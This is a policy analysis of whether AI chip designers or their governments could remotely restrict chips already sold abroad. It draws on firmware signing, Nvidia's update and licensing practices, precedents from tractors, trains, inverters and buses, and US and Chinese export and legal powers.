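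Governments would be hard to persuade to adopt any of this. Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons technology. Without that fear, the United States has little reason to give other countries a veto over chips that American companies design.

### When signatures become forgeable

Shared approval works only if nobody can forge an approver's signature. Signature schemes rely on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice, and a scheme can fail if somebody finds a faster way to solve its problem. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne recommended schemes that could withstand attacks by quantum computers, and noted that AI might speed up the development of those computers.

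AI turned out to be a more direct threat on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so chip owners can't tell from the announcement whether their firmware signatures are affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect NIST's published post-quantum standards. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

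Switching to the new standards once may not be enough. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that research by Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind two of these standards, including ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures. The research doesn't break either standard in practice, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run.

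If all seven approvers use the same signature scheme, an attacker who breaks it can forge seven signatures almost as easily as one, so a high threshold gives no protection. Using different schemes would be safer. If five signatures are needed, no more than four approvers should share a scheme, so that an attacker would have to break at least two. If all seven must sign, two schemes among them are enough.

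A forged rule change would do more damage than a forged licence. If a licence from any one state is enough to keep a chip running, an attacker who forges one can keep using a chip that should have stopped, but can't stop anyone else's chips. A forged rule change could restrict or disable every chip that installed it.

The usual remedy for an ageing cryptographic scheme is to replace it with an update. In its advice of 2 December, the US National Security Agency stressed that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength, because equipment bought today may rely on it for years (Otto). *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also warned that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later.

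A permanent layer of firmware could become that kind of equipment. It would stop a group of states from rewriting the list of signers, but it would also lock in the signature check for the life of the chip. If the signature scheme were broken, an attacker could forge the approvers' consent and nobody could repair the check. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring valid signatures under two schemes that rely on different mathematics. An attacker would then have to break both, but anyone who uses such a chip for many years would still depend on at least one of them remaining secure.

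## Whether a designer can change a device against its owner's will

Under flexHEG, several states would have to sign a rule change, whereas Nvidia chips in data centres today need only Nvidia's signature. But a signed file has no effect until it is installed, and according to Nvidia's manuals, the operator does that. To force a change, a designer needs either a way to reach the chip without the operator's help or a chip that stops working if the operator refuses the update.

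### How operators update Nvidia servers

Nvidia's DGX B200 is a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. According to Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, the technician who downloads and installs its firmware needs the network address, user name and password of the server's management computer. Switching the server off and on activates new GPU firmware, but for some security components someone must cut mains power to the server, either by unplugging it or through a remotely controlled power unit. Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* gives the same procedure for H100 and H200 systems.

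This procedure doesn't let Nvidia start an update, but anyone with the management password can, and that person isn't always the owner. A company that pays a contractor to run its servers gives the contractor this power, and a designer might find the contractor easier to persuade than the owner.

According to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, many Nvidia GPUs have a management processor whose firmware comes in the same package as the driver, the software through which the host computer uses the GPU. An operator who installs a new driver to run the latest AI software therefore installs new firmware too, perhaps without noticing. The operator can keep the old firmware by keeping the old driver.

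A chip's settings can also change without new firmware. The Linux kernel documentation describes "knobs" that software can read and change through the security processor on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, including the confidential computing mode and the configuration of the fast links between GPUs. A stored value takes effect at the next start. Chips without fast links would be much less useful for training a large model, so a setting like this could in principle serve as a restriction. But in the documented design, the driver that communicates with the security processor runs on a computer that the operator controls.

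### Running without a connection to Nvidia

By default, DGX systems get most of their software updates over the internet from Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's *Air-Gapped Installations* describes two alternatives for isolated sites. The operator can reinstall from a complete system image on removable media, or copy Nvidia's software repository onto a drive and update from the copy. The copy can take up to 250 GB, and this method can't move a system to a new major release of the operating system.

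Nvidia treats isolation from the internet as normal. Its installation guide for Mission Control, a package for managing AI data centres, labels the air-gapped route "Recommended". Nvidia also explains how to install GPU drivers on clusters with restricted internet access.

An operator whose servers are isolated from outside networks can decline any release by not bringing it in, or try it on a few servers first. The operator can sometimes also return to an earlier version. Nvidia's B200 manual has a chapter on forcing a firmware downgrade, although the company has made certain releases impossible to reverse.

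### A licence server that slows GPUs

Nvidia's virtual GPU software already works much like an expiring licence. It lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers on one server, share a physical GPU. Nvidia includes a version for AI work in its AI Enterprise package, and each virtual machine has to obtain a licence when it starts.

According to Nvidia's *Licensing* page, a virtual machine that gets no licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes, and then its computing performance falls to an idle level. If it had a licence and then lost contact with the licence server, it has seven days by default before its performance drops. It returns to full speed as soon as it gets a valid licence.

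The operator can use a licence server that Nvidia hosts or run one in its own data centre. A server that the operator runs has no connection to Nvidia, and the operator can change the seven-day grace period. But the operator still has to download licence files from Nvidia's portal, and in recent versions those files expire three years after download, according to Nvidia's licensing guide. A machine with no network connection can use a licence file stored locally.

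If Nvidia stopped licensing every customer in one country, virtual machines that rely on the Nvidia-hosted service would slow down after about a week, or 20 minutes after a restart. An operator that ran its own licence server and had downloaded its licence file a year earlier would have two more years before its machines slowed down. Operators that don't use virtual GPUs would not be affected, because Nvidia requires the licence server only for the virtual GPU drivers.

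Nvidia's documents aren't fully consistent about this. The page that limits the requirement to virtual GPUs also says that AI Enterprise software runs "with or without a valid license server connection". The page with the grace periods gives the exact penalties, so it is probably the better guide to how virtual GPUs behave.

Nvidia enforces some graphics licences through software and others only by contract. According to its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, Nvidia uses software enforcement for professional 3D graphics, even on a physical GPU that nobody shares. For ordinary office applications on the same kind of GPU, Nvidia relies on the customer to obey the contract. Nvidia can evidently slow an unshared GPU through its driver, and decides product by product whether to do so.

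Nvidia publishes the terms of this licensing, and a GPU without the licensed software is unaffected, so it is very different from the secret "remote shutdown" that the Chinese internet regulator raised in July 2025. But the company already runs a licence service that slows GPUs in other people's buildings, so it wouldn't have to create the business side of an expiring licence for whole chips from scratch.

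A hidden shutdown function is still only suspected, and the manuals can't confirm it or rule it out, because they describe only the functions Nvidia chose to document. An air gap would stop a secret command from reaching the device, but it wouldn't stop a timer or some other trigger already in the firmware.

### Off-switches for future chips

Some proposals would change the present arrangement only slightly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that chip manufacturers could add automatic location checks through a firmware update, and that the US export control office could periodically ask exporters or users to start a check themselves. An operator who ignored such a request would attract suspicion, but the chips would still work.

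*The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further, proposing that governments could require new chips to prove their location "in order to function". A chip could then stop working if its connection were broken, no matter who broke it. The paper also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases and having them rent computing power from large data centres instead. Those renting would not own a chip, so they could not refuse an update to it.

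Petrie estimated in 2024 that licensing firmware might be possible within a year for chips already in use. The chips would need three fairly common features: signature checks on firmware, rollback protection, and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests such licences for exports to countries where theft or re-export is more likely.

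Petrie and Aarne point out that the designer may not be the only company able to make the change. Several manufacturers supply components for the board that carries an AI chip, and some of these components run their own firmware. An importing state that studied only Nvidia would miss those suppliers.

Building the switch into the silicon would leave the operator less room to refuse. In Petrie's 2025 design, thousands of small security blocks each control a simple but essential job, such as deciding which way a piece of data travels across the chip. Every block keeps its own usage allowance, much like the meter in the 2024 firmware design, and stops doing its job when the allowance runs out. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use only a small part of an H100, which has 80 billion:

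10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If an isolated data centre loaded a week's licences on Monday and had a power cut on Tuesday, it would need new licences for every chip before it could resume work. Petrie's paper leaves open who should issue the licences, but the operator would have to contact the issuer often.

Ansari places built-in off-switches in the research-and-development category, which is for plausible ideas that have no working prototype. Ansari judges the main objection to remote disablement to be "political, not technical", because a single authority able to disable chips abroad would have leverage that many states would refuse to accept. Ansari therefore rates the idea as speculative on political grounds, though the technical side needs only more development. Several independent jurisdictions could share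 the authority, but Ansari says nobody has designed such a scheme in detail.

The judgement about politics fits what China and other importers have said and done. The basic technique is fairly ordinary. Ansari notes that RAND compared its licensing scheme to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

But the political objection also makes the engineering harder. A customer who has accepted an off-switch has little reason to attack it, so fairly simple firmware might be enough. A government that never agreed to the switch would have the chips, good laboratories and a strong motive to defeat it. The designer would then need the far more tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't exist yet.

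New hardware would also spread slowly. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that designers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading chips. Older chips would also take time to drop out of frontier AI development, which brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. If designers started this month, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

### Tractors, trains and inverters

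Other industries have already had disputes over who controls a machine after the sale. In spring 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, southern Ukraine, and sent some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the harvesters wouldn't start when they arrived because someone had locked them remotely. People at the dealership could also track the machines by satellite positioning.

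The thieves holding the harvesters couldn't refuse the lock, and the rightful owner presumably welcomed it. Supporters of controls on smuggled chips would like to be able to lock those chips remotely too. Importers will notice that whoever can send the command could lock an honest buyer's chips just as well.

In Poland, owners were locked out of several trains made by the Polish company Newag, which would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them in 2022. The workshop hired security researchers from the group Dragon Sector. In December 2023, they publicly reported that they had found instructions in the trains' control software that disabled a train in certain conditions, including a long stop at a rival repair workshop. Newag denied responsibility and took legal action against the researchers.

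If the researchers are right, the lock was in the software before the trains reached the workshop and needed no outside signal to trigger it, so keeping the trains off every network wouldn't have helped. The railways also couldn't have refused a function they didn't know about. They learned of it only because the workshop paid specialists to reverse-engineer the software.

The case of Deye is closer to the selective restriction that importers fear. Deye is a Chinese manufacturer of solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into a form that a house or the grid can use. In November 2024, some Deye inverters in the United States and other countries stopped working and displayed a message that their use there was not allowed. Reuters later reported that the shutdown had come from China, and linked it to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, another inverter supplier.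 Deye attributed the messages to an automatic check of whether a unit was authorised for its region.

If an owner wanted to refuse the shutdown, unplugging the inverter from the internet would block a command from China, but it might not block a check that the inverter makes by itself. Under either explanation, the machines stopped based on the country they were in, and their owners had no say.

### The Norwegian buses

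Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding region, checked its buses for this kind of control before anything had gone wrong. In 2025 it tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them, to examine how they communicated. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

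The VDL bus couldn't receive software over the air, and ScandAsia reported that its updates need a physical connection. The Yutong bus could receive software over the air, and Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says that Yutong had access to the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable.

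But Ruter also found that nobody could drive the bus remotely and that its cameras weren't connected to the internet, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). The Danish transport company Movia said the authorities had not told it of any buses being deactivated.

Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that the communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect only comfort, the display and diagnostics. This doesn't quite answer Ruter's concern about the power supply, because a bus without power stops even if nobody has touched its brakes. A British inquiry concluded in January 2026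 that disabling the buses remotely was technically possible, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore.

But the owner can refuse. Bus-News reports that removing the SIM card cuts the bus's connection at once. Ruter also said it was introducing a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect an update before it reached the bus. Other operators avoid remote updates altogether. Singapore's transport authority said that none of its twenty Yutong buses could take updates over the air. In England, where Yutong has supplied about 600 of some 30,000 buses, mechanics install the updates in workshops, according to a summary of government correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026).

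Ruter found the bus easy to isolate because its systems were only loosely connected to one another and had a single link to the outside, but it expects the next generation to be more integrated and harder to secure. Sustainable Bus notes that a new Mercedes coach can also take updates over the air, so the problem is not confined to Chinese buses.

### ASML's chipmaking machines

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and its customer TSMC had ways to disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reportedly told Dutch officials that it could do so remotely. No public report suggests that anyone has used this power.

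TSMC owns the machines and, in that scenario, would probably want them disabled. Disabling them would be against the will of an occupying army, which might manage to cut the connection in time. But the machines would still need frequent maintenance, spare parts and updates from ASML, so the army probably couldn't run them for long. A GPU with power and cooling can work for years without a visit from Nvidia, so the threat to withdraw support is weaker for AI chips than for the machines that make them.

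### What a forced change requires

In all of these cases, the device accepted the maker's software or commands, but that alone didn't let the maker force anything. The maker could do so only if the holder hadn't closed a channel to the device, the device already had a lock inside it, or there was a recurring need that only the maker could meet.

| Device | Open channel to the maker | Lock already inside | Recurring need for the maker |
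|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere harvesters | yes | not needed | no |
| Newag trains | not needed | yes, according to the researchers | no |
| Deye inverters | yes, according to Reuters | yes, according to Deye | no |
| Yutong buses in Norway | yes, until Ruter closes it | none reported | no |
| ASML machines | yes, reportedly | unclear | yes |
| Nvidia GPU without virtual GPU software | only if the operator opens one | none publicly known | only for fixes and support |
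| Nvidia virtual GPU | yes, with Nvidia-hosted licences | yes, and documented | yes, for licences |
| Future chip with a built-in off-switch | not needed | yes | yes, for licences |

Most large AI installations have no technical need for virtual GPUs, so the row for ordinary GPUs is the important one for an importing state. Nvidia's documents describe no way for the company to install firmware on those chips without being asked. Running Fleet Intelligence opens a connection to Nvidia, but the agent only reads data. An operator takes a larger risk by giving a contractor the management password or letting its servers install every new driver automatically.

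The hardest condition to rule out is that the device already contains a lock. The Newag case is a reason to take it seriously, because neither a manufacturer's denial nor an air gap would have protected the railways from trains that didn't start. But the case isn't evidence about Nvidia, which sells far more widely and would lose a great deal if researchers found such a lock in one of its chips.

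The recurring need is the condition most likely to change. Ordinary GPUs don't need a licence to keep computing, so today an operator that manages its own servers can refuse a rule change and carry on. Ruter could likewise disconnect its buses by removing a SIM card, because they don't need permission to run. Licensing firmware or a built-in off-switch would remove this option for chips, since cutting the connection would then lead to a shutdown.

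## Whether a home state could order a designer to act

Nvidia has commercial reasons not to slow down its customers' chips, and in August 2025 it publicly opposed kill switches. The US government doesn't share those reasons and might overrule Nvidia. A state that imports Nvidia's chips therefore has to consider what the US government could make the company do, and a buyer of Huawei's chips has to consider what the Chinese government could make Huawei do.

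A home state could order a designer to stop supplying updates, to put new conditions on future sales, or to sign a restrictive update for chips already abroad. The United States has stopped updates and set conditions before. No appeals court has decided whether the US government can make a company sign software it objects to, but events in June 2026 suggest the government might get the same result by other means.

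### Stopping updates for Huawei phones

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, which names organisations that nobody may supply with US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The licence requirement also covered updates. Many Huawei phones ran Google's version of Android, so suddenly cutting them off from updates would have hurt phone owners around the world.

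The department therefore allowed some support to continue temporarily. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) let companies keep sending updates and patches to Huawei phones that were on sale by 16 May 2019, and tell Huawei about security flaws. The department later clarified that, for networks already using Huawei equipment, companies could fix bugs and close security holes only if the software did not "enhance the functional capacities" of the original, according to a law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License*. A home state could draw the same line for AI chips, for example by letting Nvidia patch security holes in one country's data centres while barring it from supplying drivers that make new AI models run faster.

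The permission lasted 90 days at first, and the department renewed it several times. At the last renewal, in May 2020, the department warned that it might change or remove some of the permitted activities, as AJOT, a trade journal, reported. The permission expired on 13 August 2020, after almost 15 months. The activities that lapsed included support for existing networks and for consumer devices, according to Thompson Hine (2020), another law firm. Only a narrow permission for security research remained.

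The Huawei phones kept working, but Engadget reported that Google could no longer lawfully send them updates, so owners of models with Google's services would probably never get the next version of Android. Huawei could still update models without those services, using the open-source version of Android.

A similar order against Nvidia would probably do more damage. Huawei could still write and sign software for its own phones, because Washington had cut off only its American suppliers. If Washington barred Nvidia itself from supplying updates, nobody else could sign a fix for an Nvidia GPU.

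The legal basis for such an order looks solid. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes an exemption for widely disseminated software, and Nvidia might argue that it covers firmware anyone can download. But acting on that argument would risk heavy penalties for the sake of customers in one country.

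Washington can't add a restriction to a chip by stopping updates, but it could forbid every release except one that contains a restriction. Operators would then have to accept the restriction or run without fixes. The government wouldn't have to force Nvidia to write the restricted version, because Nvidia would want to offer it to keep supporting its customers.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Governments more often use future sales as leverage. BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 but have to comply in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two main licence requirements:

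- Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the shipper files certain reports.
- Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know that it will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

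Because American companies are exempt, two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia can face different terms for the same chip if only one has an American parent company.

"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

The rule also applies to chips already installed. Suppose a Thai company bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and in 2027 wants to rent 1,000 of them to a firm in Beijing. It would need an American licence even though the chips would not move. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days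 from 19 November, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions".

Those operators had some reason to think they were acting lawfully. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was outside its export rules. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's new claims about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but contestable. A home state can evidently change the terms of past sales by reinterpreting its own law, without the agreement of any importing state.

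The rule doesn't change how the chips work, so the Thai company's GPUs would do the Beijing firm's work just as well without a licence. To enforce the rule, Washington would have to discover the violation and then punish the company. The rule also puts pressure on governments, because Commerce plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chip sales to them.

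Licensing gives Washington a convenient way to demand technical changes, because BIS could require certain firmware before licensing a company's next order, much as Petrie suggested in 2024. The November rule doesn't require this, but it covers software related to the chips as well as the chips, according to Morrison Foerster, so some updates for Malaysian data centres might need licences too. Whether ordinary firmware updates would need them depends on how BIS classifies the firmware.

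### The order to Apple

The closest American precedent for making a designer sign software is a court case about an iPhone. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but didn't have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The county government, his employer and the phone's owner, agreed to the search. But iPhones, like Nvidia's GPUs, accept only system software that the maker has signed, so the FBI couldn't install a version without the erase feature.

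On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI by writing software that would switch off the automatic erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. Apple would also have to sign the software and tie it to that phone's identity number, so that no other phone would run it.

The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court used the Act to uphold an order that made a telephone company help investigators record the numbers dialled from a line. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on it was, and whether investigators could manage without the company's help.

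Apple refused and asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company weaken its own product, and that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It also argued that code is speech, so ordering it to write and sign code would violate its constitutional right to free speech. Apple's main practical worry was that other investigators would soon demand the same for other phones.

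The Justice Department replied that it wanted to open a single phone and that Apple's own signature requirement blocked it from doing so. In a footnote, it added that it could instead ask for Apple's source code and signing key. An importing state should take that possibility seriously, because a government with the signing key could approve new firmware without the designer's help.

The courts never settled the question. The government asked for a delay the day before the March hearing, then announced that it had got into the phone with outside help, and the judge cancelled the order. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had refused on 29 February to make Apple unlock an iPhone. The government sought a review but dropped the request in April after someone gave it the passcode. Neither ruling binds other courts.

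A chip in Malaysia would be a harder case for the government. The FBI had the iPhone, a warrant to search it, and the owner's consent. It would probably have none of these for chips in a foreign data centre. Nvidia could also argue that restricting thousands of customers' chips would harm its business far more than unlocking one phone would have harmed Apple's. Even if the government won, the operator could decline to install the update.

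### Which American powers might apply

Several other laws might let Washington make a designer act, but each has limits.

| Power | Possible use on chips abroad | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Forbid updates, or license new sales only if the designer adds a restriction | Forbids or permits supplies, but doesn't directly make a company write software |
| All Writs Act | Have a court order the designer to sign an update, perhaps to disable smuggled chips | Needs an existing court case; US warrants carry little weight abroad; judges disagreed in 2016 |
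| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | In a declared emergency, "direct and compel" dealings in property that foreigners own | Apparently untested for firmware; exempts informational materials; free-speech objections |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company put a defence contract ahead of other work | Companies may decline orders for things they don't normally supply; Congress has to renew it periodically |

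The emergency powers law has the broadest wording, and it could apply here because a GPU in Jakarta is foreign property and Nvidia is under American jurisdiction. But presidents normally use this law to freeze assets or ban transactions, and making a company write code to restrict a customer's machine would go well beyond that. The pending Chip Security Act would neither direct the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch nor forbid one.

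Export controls are the most practical of these powers. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company has fewer ways to challenge them. The Commerce Department can also privately send a company a letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement. The department used these "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to an AI developer (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

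The importing state's law might also restrain a designer. Malaysia, for example, makes it a crime to modify a computer's contents without authorisation. Nvidia's local staff could face prosecution if the company changed a customer's chips without permission, even if the US government had ordered the change. Such a law would probably deter a company with local offices more than it would deter the US government.

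### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, which had released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models three days earlier. The letter ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals everywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company cut off all users because it could not check their nationalities in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

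The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified software vulnerabilities and shown how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called this a grave risk that Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic said weaker models could do the same. It later reported that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

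Commerce eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it told Anthropic that the two models no longer needed a licence, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only for American organisations, while it discussed access for its foreign partners with the government.

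For importing states, the episode is strong evidence of political will. Washington was willing to cut off foreign users, including allies, without warning and on disputed evidence, even though this hurt a leading American company. It also didn't always need an order. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

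But the government said it was acting on a security flaw, and it wasn't trying to win concessions from another country. It also lifted the restriction after 18 days. Rozenshtein had expected the government to want to end the restriction quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The government would have the same worry about any order that disrupted Nvidia's foreign customers.

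The way the dispute ended matters for chips. Commerce had ordered Anthropic to stop providing the models to certain people, but by the time the order ended, the product had changed for every user, including those in Paris and Jakarta. Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests.

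Washington could try something similar by delaying Nvidia's export licences until the company agreed to add a restriction to its firmware. No judge would have to decide whether the government can compel a company to sign code, because Nvidia would formally be choosing to do so.

In practice, a hosted model is much easier to withdraw than an installed chip. Anthropic cut off its users within hours, but a similar order to Nvidia would have left GPUs abroad running.

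Washington has a firmer legal claim over chip updates than over access to models, but stopping the updates would have less immediate effect. An operator who downloads firmware receives a copy of it, which BIS has long treated as an export. A user who sends a question to a model receives an answer, not a copy of the model, so Harvard Law Review doubts that this access counts as an export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection, and Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later.

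Expiring licences would remove that practical obstacle, because Washington could forbid Nvidia or another American licensing authority to send new ones abroad and would not have to order Nvidia to write or sign new firmware. BIS's earlier opinions allowed remote use of software on American servers only where, among other conditions, the foreign user received no licence key, which suggests that BIS would treat the licences as something it can control. An importing state therefore has good reason to refuse expiring licences that only one country can issue, even if it trusts the designer.

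### China as a home state

Chinese law gives the government broad power to demand help from Chinese companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies may ask companies for help and operate both in China and abroad. The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same year, requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies.

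Neither law mentions firmware or signing keys. The intelligence law requires cooperation "in accordance with law". The Cybersecurity Law mainly applies to networks inside China, so it is an uncertain basis for an order about chips in Malaysia. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion arguing that Chinese law doesn't let the government make equipment manufacturers install backdoors. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the next year that the company would refuse such a request.

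The legal text may matter less than whether Huawei could refuse. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued in response to the opinion that Chinese courts offer a company little protection if the Communist Party wants something from it. Apple fought its order in open court, and Anthropic told the public about its letter the same day. No Chinese company is known to have openly resisted a demand from the security services, and the intelligence law's secrecy rule would discourage one from trying. Foreign buyers would be less likely to find out about a Chinese order, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that there have been no such orders.

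There is also no public evidence that Beijing has ordered Huawei to alter an AI chip abroad.

Beijing may be able to exploit a chip without ordering Huawei to sign an update. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. If a flaw in a Huawei product fell under these rules, Chinese officials might know about it before foreign operators had a fix, and an intelligence agency could then exploit it.

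China can stop supplies and set conditions too. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology as well as goods, so China could probably restrict updates for Huawei's chips much as the United States restricted updates for Huawei's phones. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China suspended the rule in November as part of a trade truce with the United States. The rule would have applied Chinese controls to goods already outside China, similar to the American rule a year later.

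Beijing's power over Huawei's Ascend AI chips mattered to few foreign buyers in 2025, because Huawei had sold hardly any abroad. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering small numbers of the chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not yet closed a deal.

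Huawei distributes Ascend firmware in packages that the operator installs, so a buyer that manages its own servers could decline an update, as it can with Nvidia's. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably developed or made them with US technology it wasn't allowed to use. A Malaysian company that bought Ascend chips to escape American control would depend on Huawei for firmware and could still face American penalties for using the chips.

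## Whether an importing state can check what an update does

An operator that can refuse updates still has to decide which ones to refuse. Each update is a file of machine code, and the release notes cover only what the designer chose to mention. Nvidia says its chips have no backdoors, but customers have to trust that claim unless someone independent can examine the update file and the chip.

An importing state could read an update's source code, rebuild the update file from that code, look the file up in a public log, query its chips for the version they run, and physically examine a sample of chips. No single check is enough, and even all five together leave some gaps.

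### Source code and reproducible builds

Programmers write firmware as source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler turns it into machine code, which people can read only with great effort. An expert who has the source code can look for a rule that slows chips in one country or a timer that stops them. But a designer could show inspectors harmless source code and ship an update compiled from different code.

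Reproducible builds solve this problem. The designer provides the source code with the exact tools and settings it used, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same file, bit for bit. An importing state could then check a new release in three steps:

1. It compiles the source code on its own computers.
2. It computes a hash of the resulting file.
3. It uses the designer's public key to check the designer's signature against that hash.

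If the signature is valid, the designer signed exactly the file that the state has just built from the code it read.

Most software fails this test unless its makers prepare for it. For example, a compiler may write the date into the file or arrange the code differently on different computers. A compiler can also insert instructions that aren't in the source code, so a cautious state would want to examine the compiler too.

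A match proves where the file came from, but the file could still do harm. A designer could disguise a restriction as a small programming mistake that reviewers might overlook, and call it an accident if they found it.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has run the main real-world trial of this kind of inspection. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine equipment that Huawei sold to British telecoms companies. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say on what it examined. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported to the government.

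The centre's staff held the clearance required for the intelligence services, and Huawei approved the centre's building to hold all of the company's source code. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. That year it completed 39 product evaluations and told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019).

Even so, the centre struggled for years to show that the code it read was the code in British networks. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017.

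The centre still couldn't reliably rebuild the software. The virtual machines on which Huawei compiled it contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools gave different results each time. Some components had the same version number but very different contents. The centre did rebuild one broadband product that matched Huawei's version, but no British operator could install it, because it depended on software versions that their networks didn't have. In 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board wondered whether the work was worth continuing before Huawei had overhauled its whole process.

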